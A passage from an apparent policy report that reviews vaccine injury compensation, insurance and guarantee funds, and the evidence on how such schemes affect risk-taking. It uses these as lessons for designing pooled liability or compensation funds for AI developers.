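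Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but HRSA reports that they take two to three years on average. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, and the eight special masters close about 1,300 a year, so a new petition would take about 2.6 years to reach the front of the queue.

The programme has been slower than this. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or about three and a half without the autism cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) cites these figures and notes that some lawmakers were already worried in 1989 that the process was becoming too adversarial. In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), a study of almost three decades of the programme's history, Stanford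 law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom concluded that the programme had failed to deliver the quick, simple decisions its designers promised.

Under a no-fault rule, nobody has to argue about carelessness, but the two sides can still hire experts to argue about whether a vaccine caused the injury. The Vaccine Injury Table avoids that argument for common injuries with a known link to a vaccine. It doesn't help claimants with new or disputed injuries, who need help the most.

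Lawyers' fees and costs rose from 9% of the fund's spending on claims in 2015 to 31% in 2025, while the average award fell from about $402,000 to $138,000. KFF thinks awards have probably fallen because the government added shoulder injuries, which are usually milder, to the table in 2017. Small claims still need lawyers, so legal costs make up a larger share of spending when awards are smaller. The 31% is close to the third of an award that US injury lawyers commonly charge, but the fund pays it on top of the award, and it includes the legal costs of unsuccessful claims. It excludes the cost of the government's own lawyers, medical reviewers and special masters.

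A tax on each vaccine dose funds the program, at 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against. The tax is therefore 75 cents on a flu vaccine and $2.25 on a measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. KFF reports that the fund held $4.66bn at the end of September 2025, almost 15 times that year's expenses of $314m. The fund earned more from interest ($169m) than from the tax ($131m), and the tax alone wouldn't have covered the $143m paid to claimants.

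### When victims can still sue

In 1992, six-month-old Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, a month after the government had removed her condition from the table for that vaccine. A special master ruled against them. They rejected the judgment and sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, arguing that the company could have sold a safer design.

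The 1986 Act protects a manufacturer from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" even though it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design exists. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to two, and held that the Act bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Victims can still sue over a badly made batch or an inadequate warning.

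Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that manufacturers faced other pressures to improve their designs, such as federal licensing, monitoring of side effects and the research the Act requires. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling left nobody to make sure manufacturers kept their designs up to date. Licensing establishes that a vaccine is safe and effective, but it doesn't establish whether the company could have made a safer one.

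The remaining right to sue has led some lawyers to treat the programme as a formality. One lawyer filed about 320 petitions, many of them over Gardasil, Merck's HPV vaccine, and then withdrew them so that clients could sue the manufacturers. In one of these cases, the chief special master refused to pay the lawyer's fees because medical records showed that the claimant's symptoms began before vaccination. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that people must file a petition on time before they can join the lawsuit against Merck.

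### The emergency programme

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP). Congress created it in 2005 so that companies wouldn't hesitate to supply vaccines and drugs in an emergency. Congress gave those companies broader immunity than ordinary vaccine makers have, and injured people fewer rights. The CICP figures come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

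| | VICP, to August 2026 | CICP, COVID-19 claims to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to the courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to the courts |
| Source of money | Tax on doses | Annual government budget |
| Deadline for an injury claim | Three years from first symptoms | One year from vaccination or treatment |
| Presumed injuries | 14 | None for COVID-19 as of June |
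| Claimant's lawyer | The fund usually pays | The claimant pays |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 7,407 |
| Claims found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 109 (1.5%) |

By June 2026 the CICP had paid only 60 COVID-19 claims. Strict medical standards explain only part of this. Of the 7,298 claims it denied, 76% failed because the claimant missed the deadline or didn't supply medical records. Of the claims decided on the medical evidence, 7% succeeded, still far below the VICP's rate, though some of the difference may be because the CICP's claims were weaker.

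Congress designed the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) for smaller emergencies. It received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 in response to the pandemic, according to the Government Accountability Office. An AI fund could face a similar surge if one widely used model failed.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, wants the VICP to cover more injuries, including autism. By January 2026 he had removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on the programme, according to STAT's *RFK Jr. is moving to remake a little-known vaccine panel* (2026). He can change the Vaccine Injury Table, but he must first consult the commission and the public, and opponents can challenge a change in court.

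KFF notes that the fund could go bankrupt if a common condition were added to those it covers. Autism is one example, though all the credible evidence indicates that vaccines don't cause it. The CDC estimated in 2025 that 1 in 31 eight-year-olds had autism. At that rate, about 116,000 of the children born in the US each year would have it. If a tenth of them received the average 2025 award, the fund would owe about $1.6bn a year, 12 times its tax revenue, and would run out in about three years.

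The health department planned to propose a CICP table of injuries from COVID-19 vaccines and treatments in November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. Such a table could help claimants with listed injuries, but not those who missed the one-year deadline.

The government could also change the VICP by changing its vaccine recommendations, because a vaccine can join the programme only if the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women. In January the CDC stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including those for flu and rotavirus. A federal court blocked key parts of the changes in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. In August HHS asked for public comment on whether to change the categories used for vaccine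 recommendations (*Categories Used in Federal Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026).

Members of Congress disagree about whether to repair the VICP or let people bypass it. Senator Rand Paul and Representative Paul Gosar have introduced bills that would let people sue manufacturers instead of using the programme, according to the Republican Liberty Caucus (2026), which supports the bills. In July, Representatives Lloyd Doggett and Lloyd Smucker proposed raising the $250,000 limits to $600,000, adding two special masters and moving pending COVID-19 vaccine claims into the VICP, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker.

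Two more special masters might not be enough. At the present rate per special master, ten would close about 1,625 petitions a year, roughly 325 more than people now file. But the CICP has about 6,700 pending COVID-19 claims. If vaccines account for the same share of these as of all its COVID-19 claims, transferring the vaccine claims to the VICP would add about 5,300 cases and make its backlog more than two and a half times as large as it is now.

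### Does the flat tax weaken care?

Suppose a manufacturer sells 10 million doses a year of a vaccine against one disease. It pays $7.5m in tax whether the vaccine leads to 10 awards or 100. If a safer design prevented 90 awards of $138,000 each, the fund would save $12.4m a year, but the manufacturer's tax bill wouldn't change.

The tax doesn't follow the risk of different kinds of vaccine either. From 2006 to 2024, the programme compensated about 3.1 claims per million doses of flu vaccine and 1.2 per million doses of MMR, yet the tax on an MMR dose is three times as high, though the average MMR injury may cost more. Congress originally set different rates, including $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 29 cents for polio vaccine, then adopted the flat 75 cents in 1997. Even the original tax was the same for every pertussis vaccine, so a company with a safer one paid no less.

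Many flu vaccine claims concern shoulder injuries, which can happen when someone injects the vaccine too high in the arm. The manufacturer can't control how the vaccine is injected, and a clinic that makes this mistake pays nothing extra. A flat levy on AI developers would create the same problem if it also covered harm from deployers' mistakes.

The manufacturer therefore needs other reasons to be careful. It must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a vaccine. The 1986 Act also ordered the creation of VAERS, a national system for reporting suspected side effects (Rizek, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, 2025). A company whose vaccine proves dangerous can also lose the whole product, which may cost far more than the injury claims would have.

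Manufacturers replaced the whole-cell pertussis vaccine with a better design after Congress had limited their liability, so the threat of lawsuits can't have been essential to improving the design at that stage. The newer acellular vaccines contain only purified parts of the bacterium and cause fewer fevers and seizures. The FDA approved one for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996, and doctors soon stopped using the whole-cell version.

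But Japan had switched in 1981. Japan was then mostly vaccinating children from the age of two, so US regulators wanted better evidence in infants. The US government helped pay for the large European trials that provided it. The lawsuits of the early 1980s may also have prompted some of the companies' research. The case shows that a safer design can reach the market under a liability shield, though perhaps later than it would have without one. However, the new vaccine's protection fades faster than the old one's.

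The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield is a better test of surveillance. The FDA approved it in August 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of infants with intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and can block it. The CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine that month, and Wyeth withdrew it in October. Later estimates of the risk were about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

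About 10,000 infants had received Wyeth's rotavirus vaccine in trials, so a risk of about one in 10,000 would have caused about one extra case, which nobody could have distinguished from a coincidence. Monitoring found the danger within a year because doctors reported an unusual illness and researchers could compare vaccinated infants with others. Wyeth lost its product, and the two companies that later won approval for rotavirus vaccines each tested them on more than 60,000 infants. The detection, Wyeth's loss and the later trials did not depend on the compensation tax.

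As with the US nuclear pool, the liability shield applied to the whole industry at once, so these cases can't show how much less careful it made companies.

The 1986 Act's effect on investment is a little clearer. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines the Act together with two policies that increased demand for vaccines: a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and Medicare's decision to pay for flu vaccination. It compares the diseases these policies affected with others and finds that the policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. That figure combines all three policies, so it doesn't show the effect of the liability shield alone. It does support the idea that companies invest more in a vaccine when they expect it to be more profitable, and encouraging investment was one of Congress's aims.

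### What an AI fund could borrow

Injury tables would work best for AI harms that are frequent and similar. Suppose government agencies use a model to detect benefit fraud, and its false warnings lead them to stop some people's payments. A fund could presume that the model was responsible whenever an agency stopped a payment within a week of the model's warning and later restored it. Each claimant would receive the missing money and a fixed sum for the disruption, without having to examine the model.

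An injury table would be much harder to write for people who became sicker after following a chatbot's medical advice, because their illness might have worsened anyway. In the Guillain-Barré example, researchers knew roughly how many people fall ill without the vaccine and how many more fall ill with it. An AI developer can count its users' conversations more exactly than a vaccine maker can count injections, but it usually can't see what happened to those users afterwards. It would also have to compare them with similar people who didn't use the model.

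AI models may also change too quickly for an injury table to stay current, just as they do for insurers' claims records. RotaShield stayed the same during the 11 months it took to discover its risk, but a developer might replace a model several times in that period. By the time researchers had enough evidence to add an injury to the table, the model that caused it might no longer be in use.

The VICP relies heavily on the FDA and the CDC to keep manufacturers careful, since they can keep a vaccine off the market or tell doctors to stop using it. A no-fault AI fund would therefore need more than the VICP's tax and limits on liability. If a flat levy replaced developers' liability without a comparably strong regulator, reputation and market pressure would be developers' main reasons to take care.

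The case for protecting the industry is also weaker for AI than for vaccines. Congress limited vaccine makers' liability when companies were abandoning products that protect even people who don't use them. Some uses of AI may similarly benefit non-users, but leading developers are raising vast sums and expanding under ordinary liability law. A liability shield that encouraged more investment would also increase the activity that causes the harm, so its supporters would have to show that the extra public benefits outweighed the extra harm.

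## Measured effects of insurance and guarantee funds on risk-taking

The nuclear, shipping and vaccine schemes each covered almost a whole industry at once, which left few similar firms outside for comparison. Better comparisons exist where one state changed its rules and its neighbours didn't, or where a scheme admitted only some firms.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Fuel that leaks from underground tanks can contaminate drinking water. In the late 1980s the US government began to require gas stations and other tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund to help them. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition, and fuel taxes provided most of the money.

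By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. One insurer's base price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a previous leak added 10% to 20%. An owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner, which Yin and colleagues estimate would cost the owner about $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would bear that cost and save nothing on premiums.

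| State | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. With about 26,000 sites, that is roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At $125,000 per clean-up, the saving is about $400m.

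This estimate assumes that, without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, to 3.50, then the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout the period, and the other half came from sites that closed. The two states closed sites at nearly the same rate, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leakier.

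The study largely avoids the common problem that careful and careless owners may choose different insurance, because the state funds were so cheap that practically every owner used them, and Michigan then forced everyone to switch. Its main weakness is that only one state switched. Yin and colleagues' margins of error allow for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for the possibility that something else happened in Michigan around 1995.

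Private insurance might also have discouraged owners from reporting leaks, since a claim raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because an owner who hid a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and would have had trouble selling the land. They recommend repeating the study in the nine other states that later closed their funds.

Michigan's move to private insurance changed the terms of coverage as well as the price. Private policies had deductibles of at least $5,000, and some insurers refused to cover old steel tanks. State funds could in theory refuse to pay for owners who broke the technical rules, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that they didn't always do so. Legislators regarded payment as an entitlement, and someone still had to clean up the fuel. An AI fund would have the same difficulty if refusing to pay for a careless developer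 left its victims without compensation.

Fines are a poor substitute for insurance when firms are small. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011) that a small firm that owns underground storage tanks can escape a fine by going bankrupt.

### Workplaces

In 1984 Ontario made a similar change to the price of workplace injury insurance. Employers in the same line of work had paid a flat rate, but in industries including forestry and construction the province introduced *experience rating*, which raises an employer's premium after costly claims and lowers it after cheap ones. The economists Christopher Bruce and Frank Atkins found in 1993 that the death rate in forestry and construction fell significantly after the change.

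Deaths are a better measure than injury claims here because experience rating also rewards employers for discouraging injured workers from filing claims. An employer can't easily conceal a death. But the result comes from one province, where equipment and safety enforcement may have improved at the same time.

### Drivers with less to lose

Motor insurance shows what may happen when people become insured but the insurer can't observe how careful they are. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) examines all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory.

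Because drivers who choose to buy insurance may already differ from those who don't, Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the change in insurance that compulsory insurance laws caused. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. Each one-point reduction led to an estimated 2% increase in traffic deaths, so a typical law would have increased deaths by about 5% through its effect on insurance.

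This result is less certain than it sounds. When Cohen and Dehejia directly compared deaths before and after states made insurance compulsory, they found no clear change. They suggest that people who kept driving without insurance became more careful because they were now breaking the law, and that this offset some of the harm. That is plausible, but it means the estimate depends heavily on a model of how different drivers reacted.

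*On the Road Again* also links more insurance to more deaths. Across US states from 1982 to 2006, it finds higher death rates where states had raised the minimum cover that drivers must buy. Drivers with few assets may have little reason to want that much cover, and having it leaves them with less to lose in a crash.

Some states also adopted *no-fault* motor insurance, which has each driver's own insurer pay for injuries and limits the right to sue the other driver. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that these limits increased deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. When they used only the years close to each change in the law, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

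Earlier studies of no-fault laws reached conflicting results. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that the laws increased deaths, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data in 1986 and found the opposite. Two other studies found no significant effect, and a 2001 study found an increase. Most states that adopted no-fault rules made insurance compulsory at the same time. Cohen and Dehejia tried to separate the effects of the two changes, which the earlier studies had not done.

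If the 6% estimate is roughly right, financial liability matters even to people who risk their own lives by being careless. AI developers rarely face physical danger from their own models' accidents, so if a fund takes over their liability, they have one less reason to be careful than those people do.

### Funds that protect insurers' customers

Guaranty funds protect an insurer's customers if the insurer fails, unlike the insurance that drivers and tank owners buy against their own mistakes. Most US states adopted such funds between 1969 and 1982. The funds usually charge the surviving insurers after a failure, in proportion to the premiums each one collects, so a reckless insurer pays no more than a cautious one of the same size.

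Before guaranty funds existed, customers had good reason to avoid an insurer that made risky investments. In *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, Mayers, Lee and Smith compared property and liability insurers' investments before and after states adopted the funds. The investments became riskier, but the increase was statistically significant only for stock insurers, which are owned by shareholders, and not for mutuals.

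A simple bet shows why a shareholder might welcome more risk. Suppose an insurer has $10m more than it needs to pay its customers, and it can make an investment that is equally likely to gain or lose $30m. The shareholders gain $30m if it succeeds. If it fails they lose their $10m, and the guaranty fund covers the other $20m owed to customers. The investment earns nothing on average, but the shareholders expect to gain

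½ × $30m − ½ × $10m = $10m

The fund's expected loss is the same $10m. A mutual's policyholders could also gain from the bet. But they can't sell shares in the company, and its managers can't receive shares as a reward, so the managers have less reason to take the bet.

An insurer owned by AI developers might therefore be more cautious than one owned by outside investors, but the evidence is only indirect. An ordinary mutual may have thousands of owners with little influence over its managers. Trout's proposed mutual would be owned by a few large companies, which could press for dividends or lower premiums much more effectively. Stock and mutual insurers also often sell different kinds of insurance, which may explain some of the difference between them.

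A failing insurer can also take risks by selling more policies. It receives premiums now and pays most claims later, so selling policies is a way to borrow. NBER's *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks* (1997) reports that more than a third of failed property and casualty insurers had increased their premium income by over 50% in the two years before they failed. Bohn and Hall argue that guaranty funds make this growth easier because customers have less reason to check whether an insurer is sound. But fast growth can ruin an insurer even without a guaranty fund, so the figure doesn't establish that the funds caused the growth.

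Who pays for the fund also matters. In some states, insurers can deduct their payments to the fund from their taxes, so taxpayers bear much of the cost of a failure. Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan (1997), in *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem*, found that life insurers had less risky portfolios overall in states where taxpayers don't bear this cost. They held more risky assets, but also more capital to absorb losses.

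Insurers that must pay for a rival's failure have a reason to demand strict supervision, but they lose much of that reason if they can pass the cost to taxpayers. The comparison between states is only suggestive, because states that protect taxpayers may also regulate insurers better. It is still a reason for the designers of an AI fund to be cautious about letting developers deduct their contributions from taxes.

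### Banks that insured one another's deposits

Eight US states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. Each law created a fund to repay depositors of failed member banks. The states didn't guarantee the funds, so the money had to come from the banks. Members paid a small yearly contribution and could owe a limited extra amount if the fund ran short.

Only state-chartered banks could join the deposit insurance systems in Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, though nationally chartered banks often operated in the same towns. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) uses this difference in eligibility to measure the effect of insurance. The data cover about 9,000 state banks and 1,900 national banks in those states and nearby ones from 1900 to 1920.

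They first measured how insured banks changed after the scheme began. They then compared this with the change at national banks in the same state, to remove the effects of the local economy. Finally, they allowed for any difference between state and national banks that also appeared in neighbouring states without insurance.

Insurance increased a member bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by 25%. It also lowered the bank's ratio of cash to assets by 3.5 percentage points and its ratio of capital to assets by 2.6 points. A bank with $15 of capital for every $100 of assets without insurance would have had $12.40 with it, so a smaller loss could have bankrupted the bank.

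The timing suggests that insurance caused the shift in deposits. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but their schemes didn't start until 1911 and 1916. Large amounts of deposits moved to state banks only after the schemes started. If local conditions had caused both the laws and the shift, the shift should have begun around 1909.

Most of the effect came from counties that grew crops whose prices soared during the First World War. Banks there used the new deposits to lend heavily. Crop prices collapsed after 1920. All the states' insurance schemes stopped operating during the decade, and depositors lost money in every scheme except Texas's.

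Calomiris and Jaremski also found that insurance made depositors pay much less attention to risk. At uninsured banks, deposits grew more slowly if the bank had little capital or had lent out a large share of its assets, but these warning signs made almost no difference at insured banks. Martin, Puri and Ufier (2018), in *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, found a similar pattern in daily records of individual accounts at a modern failing bank. Uninsured depositors withdrew their money, but new insured deposits largely replaced it.

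The effects were generally smaller in Kansas, where banks could choose whether to join the guarantee fund. Strong banks could stay out, so weak banks had less of other banks' money to rely on. In an AI pool, compulsory membership would stop careful developers from leaving, but it would also force them to subsidize careless ones.

The study covers one farming region and one unusual boom. In 2015, Felipe Aldunate compared three pairs of states and reached a different conclusion, finding that insured banks grew faster but did not take more risk or fail more often. Aldunate used data from only one year before each scheme and one year after. Calomiris and Jaremski argue that this was too little, and their own results show that the effects mostly grew over time.

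### Banks that policed one another

Some earlier schemes worked much better. In 1990 Charles Calomiris compared the systems that six US states had created before the Civil War. New York, Vermont and Michigan set up funds with limited contributions from banks. Indiana had no fund. Its member banks guaranteed one another's debts directly. Ohio and Iowa combined a fund with a mutual guarantee.

Members in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa had a strong reason to watch one another, because the guarantee had no limit. Each system had at most a few dozen banks, so one failure could cost every other member a noticeable amount. A board representing the banks could inspect a member, restrict its business and close it. No insured bank in Indiana failed in about 30 years.

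New York's fund ran out of money after a series of failures in the early 1840s, and Michigan's collapsed soon after it began. Members of both funds could lose no more than their limited contributions and had much less control over one another. The state schemes of the early 20th century had the same weaknesses on a larger scale, with hundreds of banks in each. Each bank bore only a tiny part of the cost of another's failure, so it had little reason to investigate the others.

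Calomiris's comparison is historical rather than statistical, and six systems are too few to isolate the effect of any one rule. Indiana's members also had little competition for much of the period. A profitable bank that is protected from competition has a lot to lose from failure, so it may be careful even without peer inspection. An AI pool could have as few members as the Indiana system, but leading AI developers compete intensely.

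### Deposit insurance in many countries

In a 2002 study of 61 countries from 1980 to 1997, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a banking crisis. The effect was stronger where the insurance was more generous, where the government ran it rather than the banks, and where legal institutions were weak.

A 2014 study by Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu suggests that the effect of deposit insurance on bank risk depends on the state of the economy. It examined more than 4,000 banks in 96 countries around the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks took more risk in countries with generous insurance. During the crisis, banks in countries with insurance were safer, probably because depositors had less reason to panic. Over the whole period the harm was larger than the benefit, but good supervision reduced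 the harm.

Deposit insurance can prevent a crisis by reassuring depositors, who could otherwise bankrupt a sound bank by all withdrawing their money at the same time. An AI compensation pool offers no similar benefit for most accidents, because paying victims promptly doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Prompt payment might still stop customers from abandoning developers that weren't involved.

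Cross-country studies can also exaggerate the harm from deposit insurance. A government may introduce it because banks are already becoming riskier, and Calomiris and Jaremski warn that researchers could then blame the insurance for a crisis it didn't cause.

### The dispute over cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft, is the closest existing market to AI insurance. Insurers have sold cyber policies since the late 1990s. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that these insurers have done little to improve customers' security, and they use this history to argue against relying on insurers to make AI safer.

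In 2019 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined cyber insurance policies and pricing rules that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many insurers used simple flat rates, and others adjusted the price mainly for a customer's size and industry. Only insurers with more sophisticated pricing rules took account of particular security measures, so a company that improved its security would often have saved little or nothing on its premium.

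Competition may have made this worse. Trout, who is more optimistic about insurance, cites critics who have documented insurers in various markets charging too little to win customers.

Defenders of insurance point to *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, such safeguards became standard because insurers grew nervous about cyber risks in the 2010s. Shavell's distinction between observable and unobservable care would predict this, since an insurer can check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication far more easily than it can judge the quality of the company's security team.

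But insurers weren't the only ones demanding multi-factor authentication. New York's financial regulator, for example, issued rules in 2017 requiring it at many of the firms it supervises. Nobody has a comparison for cyber insurance as good as the one between Michigan and Illinois, so it is hard to say how much insurers sped up adoption.

Trout replies more broadly that the result depends on the market. The single insurer Trout proposes would not have to compete on price, but like cyber insurers, it would have to price a risk that keeps changing.

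### Which features go with more care

The table groups the results by design feature. No study varied just one feature while holding everything else constant, so the last column is as important as the others.

| Design feature | Evidence | Risk-taking | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price follows risk | Fuel tanks in Michigan, workplaces in Ontario | Lower | Michigan also introduced deductibles and insurers that could refuse cover |
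| Firm keeps part of the loss | Clearing houses' own capital, no-fault motor laws | Lower when the firm keeps more | The clearing-house result is a weak correlation, and studies of no-fault laws conflict |
| Power to inspect and expel | Banks in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa | Lower | Members also had unlimited liability for one another |
| Few members | The same banks, compared with the later state schemes | Lower | The small groups also had more power to inspect |
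| Public guarantee | Life insurers, deposit insurance in many countries | Higher | Governments may adopt guarantees because risk is already rising |

Risk-based premiums and inspection by other members may each limit risk-taking without the other. Michigan's tank owners paid premiums that depended on the condition of their tanks, but they didn't inspect one another. Indiana's banks could close a reckless member without charging one another risk-based premiums. The state deposit schemes of the 1910s had neither feature, and most ended with losses for depositors.

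Those schemes had some safety rules, including minimum capital requirements. But insured banks kept their capital close to the minimum, which proved too low when crop prices fell. An AI scheme that required a retention could have the same problem if developers kept only the required amount and nobody raised it as their models became more dangerous.

The number of members is the hardest feature to judge. Members of a small group have more reason to monitor one another, but the group spreads losses less well. Each member bears 10% of a shared loss in a group of ten equal members and 0.2% in a group of 500. The evidence on small groups also comes from banks whose accounts other bankers could understand, whereas AI developers keep their methods secret from one another.

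### Who joins, and which results appear

Riskier firms have more to gain from insurance, so a voluntary scheme may attract them. At least 35% of state banks in Kansas stayed out of the state's voluntary deposit insurance scheme. David Wheelock and Paul Wilson found in 1995 that members were more likely to fail than non-members, but they couldn't tell whether insurance had made members reckless or had attracted banks that were already reckless.

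Suppose there are 50 risky banks, each with a 10% chance of failing, and 50 safe banks, each with a 2% chance. If 40 of the risky banks and 10 of the safe ones join a scheme, the expected failure rates are

Members: (40 × 10% + 10 × 2%) ÷ 50 = 8.4%

Non-members: (10 × 10% + 40 × 2%) ÷ 50 = 3.6%

Members would fail more than twice as often even though the scheme hadn't changed any bank's behaviour. Conversely, if an AI pool admitted only careful developers, its members would have fewer accidents than other developers, and the pool might get credit for safety it hadn't caused.

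Governments also choose when to create a scheme. Mississippi and Washington adopted deposit insurance hastily after bank failures, which is one reason Calomiris and Jaremski left them out of their main analysis. Political pressure can also affect adoption. Small rural banks with few kinds of borrower were the main supporters of the early schemes. *Deposit Insurance* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) contrasts the theory that such insurance protects the public with the theory that it serves banks, their borrowers and their depositors. If risky banks lobby for insurance, states with many of them will be more likely to adopt it.

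Selective publication can distort the evidence further. If 20 teams study schemes that have no effect, on average one will by chance find a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. Journals may be more willing to publish that result than the other 19. Researchers also choose which years and places to include, and these choices can greatly affect the results, as in the studies of no-fault motor laws. Michigan's result would be far more convincing if researchers found similar improvements in the other states that closed their funds.

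### From small losses to disasters

The best evidence comes from frequent losses. Yin and colleagues followed about 26,000 tank sites in Michigan for eight years after the change. This gave them more than 200,000 site-years of data, enough to detect a modest fall in leaks.

An AI pool's record would contain even fewer disasters than the nuclear one. Suppose the pool has five members, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident per year. The expected number of accidents over 50 years would be five, or four if the pool made every member 20% safer. A difference of one accident in 50 years could easily be due to chance.

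As with nuclear plants, smaller incidents are a useful substitute for major ones only if the same precautions prevent both. This is largely true of fuel tanks, because corrosion causes most of the serious leaks and a small leak tends to grow until someone repairs it. A new tank therefore prevents both minor and major spills. It may not be true of AI, since better testing could stop a model from giving customers wrong refund information without making it less likely to help someone attack a power grid.

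Insurers can also use small losses to adjust prices. A tank owner who has one leak pays more the following year and so has a reason to prevent another. But basing premiums on past claims, known as experience rating, could encourage an AI developer to concentrate on the minor incidents that affect its premium and neglect dangers that have not yet led to a claim.

Insured banks looked successful for years before their insurance schemes collapsed. Rising crop prices from 1914 to 1919 helped farmers repay their loans, so a study that counted only bank failures in those years could have missed the danger. Calomiris and Jaremski detected it in the banks' falling capital and cash. For AI developers, comparable early signs might be shorter testing periods or more releases with known safety problems. A pool would need to collect that information from the start, before anyone knew which signs predicted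 an accident.

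## Proposals for AI pools, funds and backstops

Most proposals for sharing AI losses adapt a scheme from another industry. They start from the same problem, that no single developer could pay for a catastrophe, but they differ on who should pay the rest:

- In 2024 Trout proposed a version of the US nuclear system. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) would be the only party liable for certain catastrophes, up to a cap, and would have to insure that liability.
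- Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the other leading developers pay whatever a failed developer can't.
- Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual that the leading developers would own. Trout and colleagues suggest exploring the same idea in their July 2026 report.
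- Afroze would create pools for finance, healthcare and human resources, modelled on shipowners' clubs. Large sellers and large users of AI would both have to join.
- Reti and Weil suggest selling catastrophe bonds to outside investors, in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026).
- CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses that private insurers can't absorb.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would probably gain from a law that made developers buy more of it. Trout wrote the 2024 proposal before joining. The July report has 37 authors, not all of whom endorse everything in it. They include Weil, employees of AIUC, the broker Aon and the insurer QBE, and one employee each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the proposals overlap so much in authorship and affiliation, their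 agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent proposals would be.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Who pays | What the price depends on | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped developer liability | A listed kind of catastrophe or near miss | The developer's insurer, then perhaps the state | The insurer's view of the risk | The insurer |
| Shared residual liability | Damages the developer can't pay | The developer, then its rivals | Computing power, model size and revenue | Rivals |
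| Developers' mutual | A catastrophe the policy covers | The mutual and its reinsurers | The mutual's view of the risk | The mutual and its members |
| Sector pools | Harm from AI used in that sector | One pool, then all pools, then reinsurers | Scale and safety practices | The pool's managers |
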